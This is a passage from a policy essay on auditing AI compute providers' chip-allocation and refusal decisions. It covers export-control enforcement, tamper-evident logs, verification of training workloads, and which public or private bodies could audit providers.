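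Inspections also have to come as a surprise. The committee's version refers to "periodic" audits, and Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, objects that this does not require random or short-notice inspections. Rehman has no legal background, but the practical point is sound, because a company that knows the date of an inspection has time to move or borrow chips.

As of early December 2026, the bill was close to becoming law. In *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*, Eastland cites people familiar with the talks as saying that congressional leaders had agreed to include it in the annual defence bill, which Congress had not yet passed. If the bill became law, the Commerce Department would have to require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced chips sent abroad. The committee's version gave the department up to a year to do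 so.

In March, the chip industry's trade association called the requirements untested and potentially unworkable. Bill Foster, a congressman who co-sponsors the bill, told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's representatives had said privately that the company could comply, though they never put it in writing. Nvidia's announcement about Fleet Intelligence is better evidence because the company has publicly committed to using such a tool.

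Location checks would help enforce rules about where chips may go. They could produce leads if chips approved for Malaysia turned up in China. They would be weaker against smuggling that begins inside the United States, because the committee's version covers exported chips, and a smuggler who buys chips in Texas would not have the tracking mechanism added before shipping them. A chip's location also doesn't show who is using it. A Malaysian data centre that rents all its chips to a company in Shanghai would pass every location check, so the auditor would still need its customer records to apply the November rule.

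### What a tamper-evident log can prove

A provider that learns of an audit might alter its decision log. It can make later changes detectable with a hash function, which turns any text into a short string of characters called a hash. Changing a single letter of the text produces a completely different hash.

In a tamper-evident log, each entry includes the hash of the entry before it. Suppose the provider refused the start-up because of its Hong Kong investor and recorded "ownership" as the reason, but a manager later changed this to "no capacity". The altered entry's hash would no longer match the one stored in the next entry. The manager could recalculate every later hash to hide the change, so the provider also has to send the latest hash to an outsider, such as a regulator, every evening. The recalculated log would not match the hashes the regulator already held. If the provider sent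 them only once a month, the manager would have up to a month to rewrite the log undetected.

The outsider needs only the hashes, so the provider would not have to reveal customers' names or plans. The method requires few resources, and it protects the log after a complaint or the announcement of an audit, when a dishonest provider has the strongest reason to change it.

But the log proves only what the provider wrote and roughly when. A manager could falsely write "no capacity" in the original entry, which would still get a valid hash, or never record the request at all.

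In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) measured a similar weakness in a different kind of record, the electrical current that a chip draws. He recorded the current during permitted work, then used software to flag anything that looked different. With good reference recordings, the software caught all 188 sessions of hidden training in the test, typically within three seconds. When he left idle periods out of the reference, the software raised an alarm almost continuously while the chip was idle, so the mistake was obvious. But if the operator secretly ran training while the inspector made the reference recordings, the software could later miss hidden training without any unusual alarms.

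An entry can be missing from a decision log without anyone noticing. The provider could reduce this risk by automatically giving every applicant a receipt with the number and hash of its log entry. If the entry later disappeared, the applicant could use the receipt to prove that it had applied. Certificate Transparency, a public system for logging the certificates that identify websites, uses a similar safeguard. Log operators issue a signed promise to add each new certificate within a set time, and anyone holding that promise can show that an operator has broken it.

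Receipts would not help the founder whom a salesperson discouraged by telephone. To detect such calls, the auditor would need paired tests or interviews with applicants. Receipts also would not prevent false reasons from being recorded, but the auditor could compare the entry with the ledger and find that 2,900 chips had been available.

### Which evidence tests which claim

| Evidence | Are all the terms public? | Does the provider treat similar customers alike? | Do refused customers get a reason and a way to contest it? |
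|---|---|---|---|
| Sample of the decision log | Can reveal unpublished rules that staff wrote down | Can reveal similar requests with different outcomes, if staff logged both | Shows the reasons and appeals on file, but misses unlogged refusals |
| Capacity ledger | Can reveal an unpublished reserve for the provider's own products | Shows who got chips that were free when another customer asked | Tests the reason "no capacity", but no other |
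| Paired tests | Can suggest that an unwritten rule exists, but not what it says | Good evidence for small rentals, unusable for the largest contracts | Show what applicants heard, including silence |
| Meters and location checks | No evidence | Check the ledger's figures and some rules about use or location | No evidence, except of idle chips when the provider claimed a shortage |
| Tamper-evident log | Can prove which version of the terms applied on a given date, if the provider logs them | Prevents undetected changes to the recorded order of requests | Shows whether the provider changed a reason later, but not whether the reason was true |

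## Who could do the auditing?

Most of the evidence about a provider's decisions is in its own files, so an auditor needs the power to inspect those files. The auditor must also be independent of the provider and of politicians, and have staff who can read a capacity ledger.

The auditor's mandate matters just as much. Wrongful supply means serving a customer that the rules exclude, such as a Shenzhen company buying through a London start-up it secretly controls. Wrongful refusal means turning away a customer that the published terms entitled to chips, such as the same start-up if nobody in Shenzhen controls it. An auditor that looks only for wrongful supply gives providers another reason to refuse doubtful customers.

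No existing body passes all four tests.

| Candidate | Can it compel records? | Is it independent? | Has it the staff and skill? | Does it cover wrongful refusal? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BIS | Yes | Of companies, but not of the Commerce Secretary | Knows the chips, but has too few people | Hardly ever |
| State attorneys general | Yes, under state law | Of companies and Washington, but most face elections | Good investigators, few chip specialists | Only if a state law does |
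| Competition authorities | Yes | Of companies, less so of governments | Good with contracts and prices | Only if the refusal harms competition |
| Private auditors | Only if a law or contract gives them access | Doubtful if the company chooses and pays them | Can hire both | If their instructions include it |
| An international inspectorate | Only as far as governments agree | Of companies, but not of its member states | Would have to start from nothing | Not in the main proposals |
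| Customers, rivals, employees and researchers | Not without a court | Many have something to gain | Varies widely | Yes, but they see little of the evidence |

### The Bureau of Industry and Security

BIS is the obvious candidate for checking export rules, because it administers them and can demand exporters' records. Under the November rule, it can also ask chip sellers what they know about a foreign data centre's customers.

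The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has few people for the work. It employs fewer than 200 special agents, about a dozen of them overseas, according to RedState's *New Revelations About Lutnick's Security Detail Put Commerce's Priorities Under Scrutiny* (2026). In the 2025 financial year it completed 1,840 end-use checks in 73 countries, according to its *Annual Report to Congress*. In these checks, an official visits a foreign buyer to see whether the goods are there and being used as promised. Officers posted abroad did about 88% of the checks. If there were 12 of them, each did about 135, which leaves less than two working days per check, including travel. An officer could count server racks in that time but could not read 149 refusals and compare them with a capacity ledger.

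BIS has also failed to finish some of the checks it chose to do. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement Efforts* (2026) examined exports to China and Hong Kong from 2020 to 2024. BIS selected 642 of about 9.35 million exports, or one in 14,600, for a check after shipment, though many of the exports were presumably harmless. Of the 642 checks, 99 were still open, and 23 of those had never taken place. In 13 other cases, BIS had not put Chinese companies with unsatisfactory results on its watch list. Its managers learned about the overdue checks from the auditors. BIS accepted both of the audit's recommendations.

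A month earlier, the Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement* (2026) had found similar problems in the enforcement of export controls on Russia and Belarus. One specialist looked for suspicious shipments from the past 12 months, while another went back up to five years. They kept no record of the analysis behind their choices, so nobody could check why they had inspected one buyer and not another. A provider that left its reasons out of its decision log would fail an audit. BIS cases also generally take four to five years to investigate and close, which is far too long for a start-up that wants chips for 90 days.

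More money would help with some of this. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has asked Congress for 290 more enforcement agents, and its *BIS FY2026 Congressional Budget Submission* (2025) sought $239 million for defence-related work, about twice the 2024 amount. But Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Needs Better Communication About Export Licenses With Other Agencies GAO Says* (2025) reports that BIS had not made a long-term workforce plan since 2016, although its workload had grown significantly.

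Critics also blame the present leadership for slow licensing. Senator Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, complained in a July 2026 letter that the average licence application took 62 days in 2025, up from 38 in 2023 (Senate Banking Committee, 2026). BIS's annual report, which her letter cites, puts the 2024 average at 60 days. If both sources are right, nearly all of the increase came before the present administration took office.

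Political independence is harder to fix. RedState, a conservative outlet, relays a report in The Atlantic that the Commerce Department moved BIS agents to the personal security detail of the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick. The department confirmed temporary assignments and cited threats against him. Three or four agents typically served at a time, about 2% of the total, so the effect on investigations may have been small. In CBS News' *Inside Lutnick's Commerce Department, lack of action on alleged AI chip smuggling*, a former official made a more serious allegation, that BIS officers had found suspicious activity at Southeast Asian sites that had received Nvidia chips and the department's directors did nothing. The official was anonymous, so the claim is hard to assess. The department's inspector general opened an evaluation of BIS's oversight of advanced chips on 20 November.

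The Megaspeed case shows why the mandate matters too. MeriTalk's *Commerce, Justice Detail Megaspeed Probe; AI Chip Controls Tighten* reports that the Commerce Department opened an investigation into the Singapore company in 2024 and that Nvidia put it on a no-sell list in June 2025. BIS did not add Megaspeed to the Entity List until 23 November 2026, 17 months after Nvidia acted. That was a late response if Megaspeed was diverting chips, and if it wasn't, the company had no public decision to contest in the meantime.

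BIS reports penalties of about $324 million for 2025, up from $16 million in 2024, and the large cases it describes involve supplying the wrong customers. CSIS's *Trump Administration Ratchets Up Export Control Penalties* (2026) reports that government training and outreach for exporters have slowed. With heavier fines and less guidance, a seller who has doubts about a customer is safer refusing.

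BIS does punish one kind of refusal. US law bars companies from joining certain foreign boycotts, for instance by refusing to deal with an Israeli firm because another customer demands it. A small BIS office enforces the ban, and in the 2025 financial year it settled with one company for $44,750. The sum is tiny, but the case shows that BIS can police refusals when Congress tells it to.

### State attorneys general and the gap in SB 1047

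A state attorney general can demand documents and sue, and does not answer to the Commerce Secretary. But an attorney general needs a state law to enforce, and few have staff who understand chip allocation. Many are elected, so they may be quicker to help a local start-up than a foreign one. President Trump added another obstacle in December 2025, when he ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court.

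The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), in the final text that Governor Newsom vetoed, would have required every developer of a covered model to hire an independent auditor each year from 2026. It would not have required audits of providers. The auditor would have seen unredacted documents, assessed the developer's internal controls and signed a report listing any breaches. The developer would then have published the report with only the redactions needed to protect public safety, trade secrets or other confidential information.

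The audit covered only section 22603, which set developers' safety duties. Section 22604 required companies that operated computing clusters to keep records of their customer checks and give them to the Attorney General on request, but no audit report would have prompted the Attorney General to ask. Even complete records would not have shown whether an operator had refused the start-up unfairly, because the section covered only checks on customers large enough to train a covered model.

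The whistleblower clause had the same gap. It protected employees of developers and their contractors who reported a breach of the developer's duties or a dangerous model. If a cloud salesperson had told the Attorney General that her employer recorded ownership refusals as shortages, she would have had to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which protects reports of suspected lawbreaking. That law might not have covered her, because no law required the provider to record its reasons honestly.

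### Competition authorities

The FTC can order companies to file special reports even if it does not suspect them of wrongdoing. It used this power to study cloud and AI partnerships. Without a new law, it could use the power again to ask the largest providers for the requests they refused over a year and the capacity they gave their partners and their own products in the same weeks.

But the FTC could act on what it found only if a refusal harmed competition or broke consumer law. An AI company might have a case if a provider turned it away to protect the provider's own chatbot. The start-up with the Hong Kong investor probably would not, because a provider gains no market power by being overcautious. The FTC has also lost some independence. In March 2025 President Trump dismissed its two Democratic commissioners, despite a 1935 Supreme Court precedent that had protected commissioners from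 dismissal over policy.

The European Commission opened three cloud investigations in November 2025 under the Digital Markets Act, which regulates very large platforms known as gatekeepers. Two were to establish whether Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services should count as gatekeepers, and the Commission aimed to finish them in about a year. The third was to examine whether the Act's rules suit cloud computing, and the Commission allowed about 18 months for it.

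The investigation into the rules may matter more to refused customers. The Act requires gatekeepers to publish fair and non-discriminatory conditions of access, including a way to settle disputes, but only for app stores, search engines and social networks, so making Azure a gatekeeper would not entitle the start-up to published terms. The Commission can extend the duty to other services after an investigation. Extending it to cloud computing would create something close to the missing half of section 22605.

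In Britain, the Competition and Markets Authority ended its cloud investigation in July 2025. It found that competition was not working well and recommended considering Amazon and Microsoft for "strategic market status". This would let it impose rules on them, which could require fair terms and a proper complaints process and stop them from favouring their own products. The investigation concentrated on the cost and difficulty of switching providers and on Microsoft's software licences, not on who gets scarce chips. Earlier that year, the government had replaced the authority's chair with a former head of Amazon's UK business, which made the authority look less independent.

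### Private auditors and who pays them

An accounting or technical firm could probably read a sample of refusals within weeks. It can hire chip specialists at market salaries, which a government agency often cannot. But it can examine only what a law or contract allows, and it has a reason not to upset a client.

Later measures on AI audits have not closed the gap in SB 1047. Illinois's SB 315 deals with outside audits of companies that develop frontier models. California's AB 1405 provides for a state register of AI auditors and a way to report their misconduct. The register might keep out some bad auditors, but it does not require providers to hire an auditor to examine their refusals.

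The accord signed at the White House in September 2026 comes a little closer, because Google, a large cloud provider, and Nvidia, the leading chip seller, signed it. NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026) lists them among the six signatories, with Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI and xAI. The accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). But it is voluntary, Amazon and Microsoft are not on the list, and it concerns the control of superintelligent AI, not the treatment of customers.

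There is good evidence that who pays the auditor matters. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories used to choose and pay the firms that measured their pollution. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and colleagues, 2013) reports an experiment that changed this for about half of 473 factories. The researchers assigned auditors to these factories at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had other engineers repeat some of the measurements. Auditors under the new arrangement were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution limit, and the factories they audited then polluted less.

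Checking whether a refusal followed the terms is harder than measuring smoke, so rechecking auditors' work would catch fewer dishonest auditors. Still, the same changes would be easy to make for compute audits. Providers could pay into a fund, and a public body could assign the auditors and recheck some of their files.

### An international inspectorate

In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) propose a more ambitious system for halting dangerous training runs worldwide, modelled partly on nuclear and chemical-weapons treaties. They separate writing the rules, enforcing them and verifying compliance. They compare this to income tax, where a tax code sets the rate, employers withhold the money and auditors later look for evasion. They do not assume that the political will or the institutions already exist.

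International inspectors would be largely independent of Nvidia or Microsoft, and could follow chips across borders in a way that no national agency can. Their access to records would depend on governments. Iran suspended cooperation with the International Atomic Energy Agency in July 2025, after Israeli and US strikes on its nuclear sites, and the agency could not force Iran to let its inspectors back in.

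The proposal also aims to stop excessive training runs, so its inspectors would look for compute that was wrongly supplied. The nuclear treaty at least promises its members access to peaceful nuclear technology, but nuclear inspectors do not hear complaints from countries that suppliers have turned down. Compute inspectors probably wouldn't hear such complaints at first either.

### Customers, rivals, employees and researchers

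A refused customer knows things that no auditor can find in a file, such as what a salesperson said on the phone, and employees know more. In 2025, US senators introduced a bill that would pay whistleblowers a share of the fines for illegal chip exports. It would not reward an employee for reporting that her company had lied to an honest start-up.

Rivals have the strongest motive to audit a provider and often have the expertise, but they cannot be given the files. An AI company that competes with a provider's chatbot would learn from the capacity ledger how many chips the provider had set aside for its own next model, and it might file a complaint just to get that information. In commercial cases, courts deal with this problem by letting outside lawyers and experts read secret documents on condition that they do not tell their clients what the documents contain.

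Researchers could audit from published data if it were detailed enough. US mortgage lenders must disclose each applicant's race and whether the application succeeded. In Boston, lenders rejected 28% of Black and Hispanic applicants and 10% of white ones. The public data left out credit histories and debts, so researchers at the city's Federal Reserve Bank asked lenders for them. Munnell, Tootell, Browne and colleagues (1996) report in *Mortgage Lending in Boston* that accounting for these details reduced the gap from 18 percentage points to about 8. The public data gave legitimate grounds for suspicion but greatly overstated the unexplained gap, and it took an institution with influence over banks to get the missing details.

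Published refusal rates for compute would have the same use and the same weakness. A high refusal rate for small AI companies might mean that providers favour other customers, or that the small companies have poor credit.

### Why three layers of bank checks failed at TD Bank

Several of these candidates already work on the same files at US banks. Each bank must appoint a compliance officer to run its money-laundering checks. Internal auditors or an outside firm test the compliance department's work, typically every 12 to 18 months. Government examiners then review the work of both, and they can read almost anything in the bank. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency is funded by fees on the national banks it supervises rather than by Congress's annual budget, so it is less exposed to budget cuts than BIS.

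A provider could copy this fairly directly. Its compliance officer would decide whether the start-up's ownership justified refusing it. A tester would later review the file and judge whether one shared director was enough evidence to refuse. An examiner would recheck part of the tester's sample and look for requests missing from the log. This would give three chances to catch a mistake, but all of them would come after the start-up had lost its chips.

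These layers failed for years at the US arm of Canada's TD Bank. In October 2024 the US arm pleaded guilty to conspiracy charges that included money laundering, and the group agreed to pay about $3 billion in penalties. According to the US Justice Department, the bank left 92% of its transaction volume, worth about $18.3 trillion, outside its automated monitoring between January 2018 and April 2024. Three criminal networks moved more than $670 million through its accounts between 2019 and 2023. One of the networks gave bank employees gift cards worth more than $57,000.

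Internal auditors and federal regulators had repeatedly raised concerns about the bank's monitoring, but managers kept the monitoring budget down. Auditors could report a weakness every year without being able to make the bank fix it. Compute auditors would need a public authority behind them that could set a deadline and penalize a provider that missed it.

The gap in monitoring also weakened the testing. A tester who sampled alerts could not find the transactions that the system did not monitor, because they produced no alerts. An auditor who samples a provider's decision log will likewise miss refusals that nobody logged.

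Copying bank supervision would not by itself help refused customers. Bank examiners look mainly for criminals a bank has missed, and they have seldom made a bank justify closing an honest charity's account. This is one reason banks drop lawful customers. Compute examiners would need instructions to look for wrongly refused customers as well as wrongly accepted ones, or they would push providers to turn away lawful customers too.

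### Dividing the work

The conflicts of interest suggest giving the work to three bodies.

**Private auditors** would test the files by sampling refusals and acceptances and comparing them with the capacity ledger. They would report to a public authority as well as to the provider. The authority would assign them and pay them from a levy on providers, as in Gujarat, and would bar them from selling other services to the providers they audit.

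**The public authority** would do the work that private auditors cannot. It would have the power to demand emails, question staff, enter data centres and run paired tests with real companies. It would also set deadlines for repairs and fine providers that missed them. In the United States, the FTC is a better choice than BIS because it already has investigators who understand contracts and competition. The FTC would still need a new mandate from Congress and some chip specialists.

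**A separate reviewer** would decide individual complaints about refusals. BIS should not do this, because it writes the rules that make sellers cautious and would be judging their effects. Appeals against BIS licence denials already go to the under secretary who runs BIS. Britain's Financial Ombudsman Service is a better model. It is free to customers, financial firms pay for it, and its decision binds the firm if the customer accepts it. A compute reviewer would have to decide complaints within days. It could order the provider to give a reason, reconsider a request or restore a customer's place in the queue, but not to take chips from another customer.

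The reviewer could also handle complaints from rivals. It would read the ledger and tell the rival only whether the provider had followed its terms.

The costs are uncertain but probably modest. Suppose an auditor spends three hours on each of 300 files and another 600 hours on the ledger and missing requests. At $300 an hour, that comes to $450,000 a year for each provider, or $9 million for 20 providers. Forty staff at the public authority might cost another $10 million, and 500 reviews of ten hours each, at $200 an hour, another $1 million. The total is $20 million, which Nvidia's data-centre business takes in about every 25 minutes. But $450,000 would be 4.5% of revenue for a cloud company that takes in $10 million a year, so small providers should face a shorter audit, perhaps every third year.

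### Objections to the divided arrangement

BIS and the reviewer could give a provider opposite instructions. The reviewer might find that nobody in Shenzhen controls the start-up, and BIS might later fine the provider for serving it. Congress would have to protect a provider that had shown the reviewer all its evidence and followed the decision.

BIS could reasonably object that the reviewer may not know what an intelligence agency knows, but BIS already has a way to act on such knowledge. The National Law Review article explains that, under section 744.24, BIS can require a licence by informing a company that particular chips pose an unacceptable risk of reaching a restricted use. BIS would then take responsibility for blocking the deal, instead of leaving a nervous seller to guess. If BIS used this power often, the reviewer would have little to decide, so BIS should have to report how many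 such notices it issues.

The objection that the government could misuse the arrangement is harder to answer. An authority that can open every provider's log can learn which companies are planning large training runs. A hostile administration could use audits to punish a provider for serving its critics, or to press it to move a favoured company up the queue. Leaving the logs with the providers and letting the authority see only samples would reduce the danger. Commissioners whom the president could not easily dismiss would also reduce it, but the events at the FTC make that a weak safeguard in the United States.

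Audits could also encourage providers to make their terms vaguer, because vague terms are harder to break. TensorDock's terms let it refuse an order "for any reason", so it would pass almost any audit of those terms, while a provider that promises to serve customers in order of request could fail one. A law that required audits would therefore also have to require providers to set an order of priority and a closed list of grounds for refusal.
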